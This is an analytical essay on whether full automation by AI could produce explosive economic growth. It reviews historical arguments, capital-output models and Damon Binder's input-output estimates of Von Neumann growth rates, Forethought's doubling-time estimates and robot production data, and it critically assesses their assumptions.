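Davidson's case for expecting such growth is mainly historical. In the data he uses, annual growth in world output passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He explains the acceleration by a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in rich countries around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they got richer. Machines that replace workers would restore it, because investment could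 then increase the supply of labour.

Davidson accepts that the ancient data are unreliable and that many bottlenecks could intervene, but he puts the chance that one of them would prevent 30% growth at less than half. He points out that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, that some businesses grow by 30% a year, and that bacteria can double in ten minutes. None of these examples is very close to 30% growth of the world economy. A growing business can buy machines from the rest of the economy, but the world as a whole can't, and bacteria reproduce without industrial equipment. Davidson calls the arguments on both sides speculative. He gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability of more than 10% in his conclusion and about 30% in a later appendix.

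Hanson (1998) had earlier asked, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, what kind of technology could produce very fast growth. His accounting is the same, except that he counts human skills as capital. He estimates that in 1995 the world's capital could reproduce itself at 15% a year before depreciation, and that 56% of it was being used to do so. That gives growth of 8.4%, or 3.4% after subtracting 5% for depreciation. Using all the capital to make more capital would have raised growth only to 10%. The 15% depends on a guess about how much of the return on investment goes to the investor, which Hanson admits is somewhat arbitrary.

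To grow much faster, the economy would need a much higher return on investment, and Hanson argues that the return has to rise on even the worst investment anybody makes. Investors race to start each project as soon as it looks worthwhile, which uses up most of the extra profit from the good ones. A technology that greatly improves a few kinds of capital therefore does little for overall growth. For example, he observes that most of what consumers paid for electricity at the time covered delivery, which they would still need if generating it cost almost nothing. He thought it unlikely that any single technology could be broad enough, although the accumulated effect of many might be by around 2150.

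Machines that could do any job would come much closer to meeting this condition than the technologies Hanson had in mind, since nearly all production uses labour. They wouldn't improve everything on his list of possible bottlenecks, which includes land and regulatory approval. In a 2001 paper, Hanson modelled machine intelligence directly and found that growth could rise from 4.3% a year to about 40%, the rate at which computing was improving. Growth can exceed the 28% ceiling because, as computers get cheaper, the same investment buys more machine workers.

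### The price of a machine worker

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to reach 30% without any technological progress. They start from the American economy in 2019, when about 180 million workers used $70 trillion of capital to produce $20 trillion of output, a capital-to-output ratio of 3.5. They let investors build both AI workers and ordinary capital, in whatever mix gives the fastest growth. They estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and the price of AI chips at the time. At that price, growth reaches 30% with an investment share of only 20%.

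Their result implies a capital-output ratio of about 0.66, counting the AI workers as capital. The ratio is so low because each AI worker gets very little equipment. American workers in 2019 had about $390,000 of capital each, while AI workers in the model's fastest-growing mix have about $6,400 each, a sixtieth as much. The model allows this because it uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which assumes that labor can replace equipment without limit. That assumption is as doubtful for factories as it is for laboratories.

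The growth rate is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. Repeating their calculation with an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1 gives a ratio of capital to output of about 1.8, and growth of 11% instead of 30%. If AI workers needed as much equipment as human workers do, the ratio would be about 3.6 and growth less than 6%.

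These figures leave out depreciation and the cost of bodies for the AI workers. Depreciation is high for AI chips. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if capital lost 30% of its value a year, the investment share would have to double to 40% to keep growth at 30%. They also mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, growth at an investment share of 20% would be about 7% before depreciation, even with the Cobb-Douglas formula.

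Falling prices would work in the opposite direction. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of a given amount of computing halves every two and a half years, and robots should get cheaper as firms make more of them. They don't strongly endorse their calculation, and consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all human work. The calculation shows that full automation could lower the capital-output ratio far enough for 30% growth, but it is much weaker evidence that this would happen.

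### Whether output would stay proportional to capital

Samuel Hammond criticises this whole line of argument in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. His main target is the AK model, the special case in which output is proportional to K^α and α is exactly 1. If α is even slightly lower, diminishing returns mean that accumulating capital can't sustain growth forever, and if it's slightly higher, output becomes infinite within a finite time. Economists call this dependence on one exact value a knife edge, and Hammond says it is why they usually treat the AK model as a toy. He adds that explosive growth follows trivially from assuming the model.

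He also doubts that growth in one industry carries over to the whole economy. A pizzeria might keep reinvesting its revenue to make more pizza, but its customers would eventually tire of it and want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza don't necessarily help with hamburgers. If owners spent their entire income on more capital, he expects production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. That is a good reason to doubt that an economy could reach the 28% ceiling.

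The knife edge matters a great deal in the very long run but much less over ten years. The table shows how much the output of the economy in the earlier example would grow if it invested everything it produced for a decade and technology did not improve.

| Value of α | Output after ten years |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (human workers, fixed in number) | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times |
| 0.95 | 9.4 times |
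| 1 (AK model) | 12 times |

With α at 0.9, growth would eventually stop, but only after capital had grown by a factor of about 170 million. Other limits would surely apply long before that.

Trammell and Korinek give the best reason to think that α would be close to 1. After full automation, the main input that investment can't increase is natural resources, which receive less than 5% of income. If that share stays the same, α would be about 0.95. They show that growth would then be much faster, even though returns to capital would still diminish. Better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. This process turns TFP growth of 1.25% a year into output growth of about 1.9% a year when α is a third, and 25% when α is 0.95.

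This counters the claim that fast growth needs α to be exactly 1, but growth would settle at 25% only in the long run. If the capital-output ratio were still 3 when full automation arrived, and the world kept investing 26% of its output, growth would take more than fifty years to reach even 10%. Growth would rise much sooner if technology were also advancing ten times as fast as usual, because the capital-output ratio would fall faster.

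Erdil and Besiroglu respond to the knife-edge problem by arguing that if machines also do the research, the extra ideas can make up for diminishing returns to capital. Using the estimates from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, they calculate that growth would keep accelerating as long as α is above 0.68. Hammond objects that those estimates come from present conditions and that the returns to research would probably fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. It's hard to know who is right, since nobody has observed an economy where machines do the research.

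*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives explosive growth without starting from the AK formula. In its model, production generates data, which makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones. With a fixed capital stock, the last stages of automation are very slow. When people can also invest in more capital, output explodes in finite time, even if machines wear out quickly and no task can easily replace another. This is evidence that explosive growth isn't peculiar to the AK model, but the paper's result depends on data continuing to improve machines in every task.

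Hammond's criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust predictions of endless acceleration. But over a single decade, a modest departure from α = 1 matters less than whether the capital-output ratio is 3 or 0.7.

### What a single average leaves out

A ratio of 3 for the whole economy includes much capital that has little to do with making machines, such as houses and shops. Suppose that $100 of the $300 in the example is housing, and that it provides $10 of the $100 of output. The rest of the economy then produces $90 with $200 of capital, a ratio of about 2.2. Its ceiling is 40% a year instead of 28%, which is enough for a 19-fold rise in a decade. These proportions are illustrative. But robots don't need houses, so a rapidly growing industry wouldn't have to build them at the same rate.

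The average also reflects the hours that people work. A factory that runs one eight-hour shift a day might use $2 of capital for each dollar of annual output. With machine workers it could run around the clock, which would triple its output and cut the ratio to about 0.67. Even if its equipment wore out three times as fast, at 15% a year instead of 5%, its growth ceiling would rise from 45% to 135%. Many steelworks, refineries and chip factories already run around the clock, so they would gain much less.

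Other omissions make today's average too low. It doesn't include the chips and robots that would replace human workers, which could cost more than the equipment those workers use now.

For an industrial explosion, the ratio of capital to output matters most in the industries that produce capital. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can make more machines without human help, but consumer goods and services still need people. Capital could then grow at the full AK rate while consumption grew much more slowly. For example, if output of consumer goods rose with the cube root of capital, capital growth of 21% a year would raise consumption by about 7% a year.

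However, counting only the capital in machine factories would make the ratio too low. These factories buy steel, electricity and transport from other industries, so making each new machine also uses part of those industries' capital. Counting all of it requires an industry-by-industry calculation.

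## How fast an automated industry could reproduce its own capital

The smallest economy that illustrates this calculation has two industries and no human workers. One industry makes machines and the other makes energy. Making each machine uses up 0.2 units of energy. It takes one machine to produce one machine a year, and two machines to produce one unit of energy a year.

Suppose this economy owns 14 machines. Ten of them make ten new machines a year and use 2 units of energy, which is all the other four can supply. The stock therefore grows by 10/14, or about 71%, a year. Making one machine a year takes one machine in the factory and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 of a machine in the power plant, so the growth rate is also 1/1.4. Counting only the machine in the factory would give a rate of 100%.

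The mix of industries also affects how fast the economy grows. With twelve machines in the factory and two in the power plant, there would be only enough energy to make five machines a year, so growth would start at 36%. The fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting everything it makes is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out how to calculate it. An economy reaches this rate only when its industries are in the right proportions.

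The 71% is a continuous rate. New machines start making more machines as soon as they exist, so growth compounds to about 104% over a year, and the stock doubles in slightly less than a year. Economists often write such a rate as 0.71 a year, and the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by that rate. Growth of 34% a year, which would fit a century of output into a decade, is a continuous rate of 0.29.

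Wear comes straight off the rate. If 10% of the machines wore out each year, growth would fall from 0.71 to 0.61.

### Waiting for new machines

Now suppose that every new machine takes six months to deliver, install and test, and that none wear out. The machines that enter service today left the factory six months ago, when the economy was smaller and made fewer of them. For each machine the economy now makes per year, it has 1.4 machines in service, so growing at a rate g takes 1.4 × g additional ones a year. The number that arrive is only e^(−0.5g):

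1.4 × g = e^(−0.5g)

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.54 per year. At that rate, output grows by 31% in six months, so machines enter service at only 76% of the rate at which factories now produce them. Dividing 0.76 by 1.4 gives 0.54. The stock doubles in 15 months instead of just under 12.

The table extends the example to longer lags. The last column shows what happens if better designs halve the number of machines each industry needs.

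| Lag before a new machine works | Growth rate | Growth rate with half the machines per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| 6 months | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 1 year | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Halving the capital required doubles the growth rate if construction is instantaneous, but raises it by only 45% if construction takes two years. The faster an economy could otherwise grow, the more this delay slows it, so beyond a certain point shortening construction matters more than using fewer machines.

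### From two industries to several hundred

An input-output table is an official record of what each industry buys from every other industry. Economists can use it to set up the same problem for a real economy. If x is the list of every industry's yearly output, then steady growth at a rate g requires:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here A·x is the materials, energy and services that industries use up in production. B contains the capital that each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so g·B·x is the new capital that growth requires. D·x is the capital that replaces what wears out. Nothing goes to consumers or exports.

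For the two-industry economy, with m for machine output and e for energy output, the equation becomes two short lines:

m = g × (1 × m + 2 × e)

e = 0.2 × m

Substituting the second into the first gives 1 = 1.4 × g, as before. With hundreds of industries, a computer has to find the growth rate and the proportions between industries together, which is an eigenvalue problem. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, one of the solutions has positive output in every industry, and its g is the Von Neumann growth rate.

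Modellers include a lag of τ years for a type of capital by multiplying its entries in B by e^(gτ). The unknown rate g now appears in the multiplier too, so they start with a guess for g, solve the problem to get a new value, and repeat with that value until the rate they put in matches the rate they get out.

### American industry without workers

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), applies this method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online posts. He combines the government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 398 industries, with official figures on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. The capital comes to about $34 trillion, including roughly $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities that private industry relies on. He then assumes that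 machines replace all workers but that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods.

If those machine workers cost nothing and plants run for the same hours as in 2017, the growth rate is 0.61 a year, a doubling every 1.1 years. The economy-wide averages used earlier, a capital-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5%, give a maximum of only 0.28 a year.

The difference comes mainly from what the economy makes, since it needs no new homes or restaurants. Construction and machinery would make up about 37% of its output, compared with 6% in the United States now, and machinery's share alone would be 16 times what it is today. About half of the capital in this mix is structures, which typically lose 2–4% of their value a year, and most of the rest is equipment, which loses 10–20%. That suggests average depreciation of around 9% and a capital-output ratio of roughly 1.4. Moving the present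 economy to this mix would take several years.

Unlike Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder doesn't assume that machine workers can do with far less equipment than people. A car plant staffed by robots needs as many presses and as much floor space per car as one staffed by people.

Running plants for longer hours raises the rate considerably. The Census Bureau asks American manufacturers how much they could produce at full capacity, and how much in a national emergency, when they would operate around the clock except for maintenance and similar stops. Binder uses both answers, and a theoretical maximum with no stops.

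| How intensively plants run | Free labour | Labour at Binder's central cost | Robots and computing ten times dearer | Central cost, plus lags and costlier mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| At full capacity, existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Emergency, around the clock | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

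He expects a robot economy to operate between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance faster than people, but tools would still wear out and equipment would still need to cool. His figures assume that a machine loses the same value each year no matter how heavily it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would be about 0.025 lower and the theoretical maximum about 0.09 lower.

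The last column includes an average lag of one month before new equipment is useful and six months before new structures are. Builders spend money gradually, so the average dollar is spent about halfway through construction, and a six-month lag corresponds to a building that takes a year. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Much longer delays would slow growth without stopping it. An average lag of two years for structures, or about four years of construction, would lower the rate in the emergency row from 0.79 to 0.49, even if equipment arrived instantly.

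The last column also doubles the capital needed for mines and wells, to allow for depletion and a move away from fossil fuels. This allowance is mild, since Binder's own figures for running everything on solar power and batteries are considerably lower.

An economy growing at 0.59 a year would be 19 times as large after five years, and one growing at 0.95 would grow that much in just over three. Every rate in the table is above the 0.29 needed to do so in ten years. These times start once the economy has the right mix of industries, and they assume it consumes nothing. Reinvesting less would lower every growth rate and lengthen the times.

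Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers unreliable, the rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The rate for the United States is also 0.54 on this data, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. So the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry. But the check can't reveal a fault in the method, because it uses the same method for every country. It also leaves out China, for which Binder found no reliable data. He expects the Chinese rate to be somewhat higher, because production there uses more labour.

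### What the machine workers cost

The drop from 0.61 to 0.56 reflects the cost of replacing people with robots. Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000 without an onboard computer and, by working around the clock, replaces about four full-time employees. If its work is worth $30 an hour, the robot would produce about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

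The robot's computation runs in a data centre. Binder prices a server with eight AI chips at $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Using Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain, he concludes that one server could replace about 130 workers. That is roughly $3,300 of computing capital per worker, less than a quarter of the $15,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu assume.

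These amounts are small compared with the value of the equipment that people already use. The $34 trillion of capital in Binder's tables, divided among the 180 million workers in Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, is about $190,000 per worker. Replacing a manual worker requires about $7,500 more for a quarter of a robot and $3,300 more for computing, which together add roughly 6%.

Binder's essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) claims that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in his own results, with plants running as in 2017, the increase cuts the annual growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33, a significant drop of two-fifths, and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. Growth would still be extremely fast, at about 39% over twelve months.

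The computing requirement could also be a hundred times Carlsmith's central figure, rather than ten, because his plausible range for the brain's computation covers four orders of magnitude. Computing capital would then cost about $330,000 per worker and nearly triple the total. A simple calculation from capital per worker gives a growth rate of about 0.15 a year in this case, or a doubling time of more than four years. The same method comes close to Binder's result for tenfold costs. Binder would reply that such costs wouldn't last, because the price of a fixed level of AI capability has been falling quickly. He expects even an AI that starts out as expensive as a human worker to cost a fraction as much within a year. That reply relies on technological progress, which the main calculation leaves out.

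### Methods chosen for cheap labour

Firms in 2017 chose their methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. A fully automated economy would face the opposite conditions. Binder therefore regards using the 2017 methods as a conservative assumption, and he lets industries change them in a later part of the series.

This version starts from 0.68 a year, with plants on emergency hours and new, more detailed lags. Binder assumes that AI eliminates the wait for permits and matches the fastest construction anyone has demonstrated.

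The change he is most confident about is removing things that exist only because people work in a business, such as offices, payroll departments, staff lunches and drivers' cabs. That raises the rate to 0.88. Three further changes bring it to 1.28:

- Average plants close part of the gap with the best ones. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder treats around a third of the spread between plants as something that better management and equipment could remove.
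- Firms build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billion-fold during the life of a 30-year machine, so nearly all of the machine's work comes when it has become a negligible part of the capital stock.
- Firms use more workers and less equipment. Binder calculates that robots and computing would do a person's work for about 8% of the present wage, and about half of all industries respond by more than halving their equipment per unit of output.

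Older American production methods would raise the rate further. Binder finds that, assuming free labour, the Von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, manufacturers mostly progressed by replacing workers with more and better machines. Each worker produced more, but each ton of steel required more capital. When robots are cheap, an old mill with fifty workers and little machinery can be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and much more machinery.

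For each of 97 comparable goods, Binder has a computer choose the best American production method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. A firm that adopts a 1947 method must take all of it, including 1947 construction and business services. Combined with most of the earlier changes, this brings the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year. His central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

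A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* defends this approach by arguing that the methods have all run at scale, now or in the past. That is a good argument for the historical methods, but it doesn't apply to all the other changes. In the more optimistic version of the cheaper equipment, the limits on what engineers could save are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and aren't based on measurements. The shift towards using more labour relies on elasticities that economists estimated from small changes in wages, and Binder applies them to a fall of more than 90%. The most cautious combination, which removes what only people need and uses old methods only for goods measured in physical units such as tons, gives 1.12.

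The decline since 1947 also suggests that technological progress does not always speed up industrial growth, because over seven decades of progress the capital-goods industries came to use more capital per unit of output. A technology explosion would help industry reproduce itself faster only if researchers tried to save capital instead of labour, which they would have a strong reason to do if machine workers were free. Even so, according to Trammell and Korinek, automating research might not produce very fast growth unless production were automated too.

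### Doubling times from factories, robots and rats

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar figure with much simpler arithmetic. American manufacturing has capital worth about two years of its output, so it would double in roughly two years if it produced only more of its own capital. They argue that cheap robot labour and round-the-clock operation would more than make up for the construction delays and labour costs that this calculation leaves out. They add that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

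This approach counts only the value manufacturers add to the materials and energy they buy. It works if their suppliers need about as much capital per dollar of output as manufacturers do, but power companies need a good deal more. Binder's tables include those suppliers, and his doubling time of around a year is some evidence that this approach isn't badly wrong.

For a second estimate, Forethought imagines humanoid robots that cost $100,000 each and do $240,000 worth of manual work a year, so each would earn back its cost in five months. But the present price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner expects to use the factory for many years. If the factory's cost is normally spread over ten years and the robots double every year, that charge rises tenfold. Including this increase and the extra cost of hurried construction lengthens the doubling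 time to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human planning and design shortens it to about a year.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder and a colleague suggested the note's factory method and Davidson commented on Binder's series. Forethought also gives less weight to the robot method, and its appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", which is less specific than one year. For comparison, the world's robots took six years to double most recently, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

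Forethought expects growth to accelerate from there. In many industries, costs halve with every one to ten doublings of total production, and Forethought estimates one to five for robots. When robots cost half as much to make, they can multiply twice as fast. If costs halve every three doublings, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. These times add up to six years, at which point growth would be infinitely fast, so something must stop the process earlier.

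Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could double in number by comparing them with living things. Bacteria populations can double in hours, but bacteria are probably too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days under ideal conditions. Rat populations can double in about six weeks. They conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

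They also check whether robots would fill the planet before costs had fallen that far. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could support a hundred trillion humanoid robots, a billion times the number built so far. Extending the cost trends to that many robots gives a final doubling time of a few days in the conservative case, a few hours in the middle one and less than a second in the aggressive one. No factory will double in less than a second, so the trends can't hold over the whole range.

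Animals are also a doubtful guide, because a rat population can double in six weeks only if it has plenty of grain. Ignoring the fields that grow the grain is the same mistake as ignoring the power plant that supplies a machine factory. Mines, smelters and power stations would have to double along with the robots, and Forethought acknowledges that any type of capital that gets cheaper more slowly could limit the growth of the rest.

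Construction lags would also have to almost disappear. If new machines in the two-industry economy still took six months to start working, doubling every week would require machines more than three billion times as productive. Forecasts of doubling in days or weeks are therefore better understood as being about a radically different technology, such as the molecule-scale machines that Forethought also discusses, than about factories.

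### Weak points in Binder's estimate

An input-output table records what the average plant in an industry buys, but growth depends on what the next plant will need. The next plant may well be better than average because it is new. It may also need something that doesn't show up in the average. In the two-industry economy, suppose machine factories need a special kind of energy that takes six machines per unit instead of two. The growth rate would then be 1/2.2, or 0.45, but a table that averaged this energy with much larger amounts of ordinary energy could still show about two machines per unit.

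Binder's evidence on this point is mildly reassuring. He gets a free-labour rate of 0.57 with 71 industries instead of 398, so more detail has tended to raise the result. But the detailed version has less detail on capital than on purchases, because the official capital figures cover only about 70 groups of industries. Binder gives every industry in a group the same capital per dollar of output, so makers of advanced chips, whose factories are among the most expensive in the world, get the average for electronics. He doubts that chipmaking would be a bottleneck, but accepts that a broad category could contain one that the averages don't show.

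The tables also measure everything in dollars, but prices cancel out as long as every buyer pays the same price for the same product. Suppose that in the two-industry economy a machine costs $10 and a unit of energy costs $5. Each dollar of machines then uses 10 cents of energy, and each dollar of yearly energy output needs $4 of machines. The capital behind a dollar of machines is $1 + 0.10 × $4 = $1.40, as before. If the price of energy doubles, those figures become 20 cents and $2, and the total is still $1.40.

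A category such as machinery includes products as different as pumps and precision machine tools. If a rapidly growing economy needed more of the products that are hardest to make, physical quantities estimated from the dollar figures would be wrong.

The way statisticians value old equipment could cause a larger error. Binder uses the net value of each industry's capital, after subtracting depreciation. A ten-year-old press may be valued at a third of its original price and still stamp as many parts as it did when new, but an expanding economy has to pay full price for another one. If equipment worked perfectly until it was scrapped, new capacity could need nearly twice as much capital as the tables show. The rate for plants running as in 2017 would then be nearer 0.35 than 0.61, even after allowing for young equipment needing little replacement. Most equipment becomes less productive or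 more expensive to maintain as it ages, so the true error is probably smaller.

How the work was done adds other uncertainties. Binder published the series as online posts, not as a peer-reviewed paper. AI systems helped with all of it, and he describes the appendices, which contain most of the method, as less polished and written with heavy AI assistance. In May 2026 he revised his assumptions about robots and computing, which moderately lowered the growth rates. The basic method is well understood, though, and the economist Wassily Leontief was already using input-output tables in the 1940s to project how much steel the United States would need. Someone with the same public data could check Binder's main result.

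The calculation is not a forecast. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, to an online forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right. Growth could be slow even with full automation if people chose not to reinvest most of what they make, though Binder argues that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. Without full automation, a high Von Neumann growth rate has little effect on actual growth. The American economy had more than twice as high a Von Neumann rate in 1947 as in 2017, but it grew by only a few percent a year because it couldn't manufacture the workers to run the extra machines.

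## Building the first automated industry from today's economy

The Von Neumann growth rate describes an economy whose industries are already in the right proportions, and today's economy is far from those proportions. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% of American output to 6.7%, fabricated metals from 1.0% to 6.4% and electronics from 1.1% to 6.4%, in addition to the much larger shares needed for machinery and construction. Most American businesses serve consumers, and a restaurant can't make machine tools. The missing capacity has to come from the few industries that make capital goods now.

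If only one of the two-industry economy's 14 machines were in the machine factory, the other 13 would produce 6.5 units of energy a year, of which the factory would use 0.2 and households 6.3. The factory would make one machine a year, so the stock of machines would grow by 7% a year instead of 71%.

If households keep all their energy, the part of the economy that can grow consists of the one factory machine and the 0.4 of a machine that powers it. This part can grow at the full rate of 0.71 a year, but it must grow from 1.4 machines to 15.4 before the total stock doubles. That takes 3.4 years, compared with just under one year for an economy with the right proportions. The next doubling takes 1.5 years and the one after that 1.2, because the growing part is by then most of the economy.

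### How small the start could be

Binder begins with an even simpler model, in which investors build a separate automated sector beside the ordinary economy. Each year they put a share f of GDP into it. The sector also reinvests everything it makes, which expands its capital at the Von Neumann rate, g. If K is the sector's capital and Y is the ordinary economy's GDP, which stays constant, then the capital added each year is:

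K′ = g × K + f × Y

Starting from nothing, after t years the sector has:

K = (f × Y / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the ordinary economy, which happens when K reaches v × Y, where v is the capital-output ratio. Solving for t gives:

t = ln(1 + g × v / f) / g

The table shows the result in years for v = 3. The middle column is close to Binder's main estimates of g, and the left column is close to his result when robots and computing cost ten times as much.

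| Share of GDP invested each year | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 15 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Binder treats 13% of GDP as a rough upper limit, because the United States now spends about that share on structures, equipment and housing. For the whole world, 13% of GDP would be about $16 trillion a year, and 0.1% would be about $126 billion.

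Investing a hundredth as much delays the doubling by roughly ln(100)/g years, the time the sector takes to grow a hundredfold by itself. When g is 0.6, the delay is about 7.7 years. In the 1% case, after five years the sector has about a tenth of the capital it needs, but it builds the rest in less than four more. By then outside investors have contributed about 9% of one year's GDP, and the sector has built capital worth nearly three years of GDP.

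The delay is much longer if the sector grows slowly. If machine workers need a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, the sector would grow at roughly 0.15 a year, and starting at a hundredth of the size would cause a delay of about 31 years. The capital-output ratio matters less because it is inside the logarithm. Lowering it from 3 to 1.4, the rough figure for an economy that mostly makes capital goods, shortens the 8.7 years only to 7.4.

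The formula also assumes that the sector is self-sufficient from the first dollar invested. Binder describes the autonomous sector as needing neither human labour nor inputs from the rest of the economy. This is plausible for a large sector that includes everything from mines to chip factories, but hard to believe for a small one. An advanced chip factory costs $10–25 billion, so $126 billion would pay for five to twelve of them, with nothing left for mines, steelworks or power stations.

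A small sector would therefore have to buy many things from ordinary firms. That works as long as its orders are small compared with what those firms can make. Suppose a part that only ordinary firms produce makes up 5% of the value of all new capital, and their total output of it is worth 0.1% of GDP. The automated sector could then add capital worth at most 2% of GDP a year, and would need 150 years to accumulate capital worth three years of GDP. If production of the part doubled every three years, this would take about 15 years, and if it doubled every year, less than seven. In this example, the suppliers' growth rate matters far more than the size of the initial investment.

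### The transition with 71 industries

Binder models the transition in more detail using a 71-industry version of the American input-output tables. He imagines a planner who decides, at every moment, how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. In the notation of the earlier input-output equation, the planner has to satisfy:

B·k′ ≤ x − A·x − D·k − c, with x ≤ k

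Here k is each industry's capacity, k′ is the capacity it adds per year, and c is consumption. The planner can build new capital only from the output left after industries have used their materials, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied consumers. No industry can produce more than its capacity, but the planner can leave plants idle.

Binder holds consumption and trade at their present levels and has the planner make the economy as large as possible by the end of the period, in the proportions that grow fastest. The exact goal makes little difference over a long enough period, because whether the planner wants electricity or shoes, the best plan is to build up the capital-goods industries first and switch to the final product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by taking a detour to a motorway.

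Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry needs energy. The table gives the time in years for each successive doubling of energy output.

| Scenario | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
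|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present operating hours | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Labour at Binder's central cost, present hours | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Central cost, plants running around the clock | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Around the clock, half-year lag | 4.1 | 1.9 | Not reported |
| Around the clock, one-year lag | 5.6 | 2.2 | Not reported |

A one-year lag adds 3.2 years to the first doubling but only 0.8 years to the second, because the economy has to go through several generations of machines before energy output can first double, and the lag delays each one. In the two-industry example, the growing part doubles about three and a half times before the economy as a whole doubles once.

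Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, which puts the first doubling at about four years. That estimate assumes plants run around the clock from the first day, when there would be few robots to work the extra shifts. At present operating hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even without a lag. If a half-year lag added as much time at those hours as it does with around-the-clock operation, the total would be about six years.

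He acknowledges that the model starts with a mature automated economy, whereas real builders would need time to learn automated construction and investors to redirect their money. But the economy will probably have moved some way towards automation and capital goods before machines can do everything.

A real economy also has no planner, so investors would compete for the same machinery and construction workers without knowing what others were building. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. Higher prices would encourage owners to restart idle plants, but each dollar of investment would buy less capital.

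Dismantling existing capital would help little. The United States has about $50 trillion of structures and equipment, and Binder tests letting the planner take some of it apart and reuse the components. Even if nothing is lost, energy output doubles at most a few months sooner. Most of the capital is still producing things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use in a factory. Letting households put off buying durable goods, such as cars and appliances, also has almost no effect, because Binder counts them as less than 2% of consumption.

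### How quickly manufacturers could make robots

The model includes a robot population that starts near zero, passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, with plants running around the clock. Evidence from manufacturers gives some idea of whether that is possible. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate current production and its recent growth:

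| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. The number of humanoids is growing much faster, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. The slow growth of robotic arms isn't a good guide either, since it mainly reflects demand from established industries.

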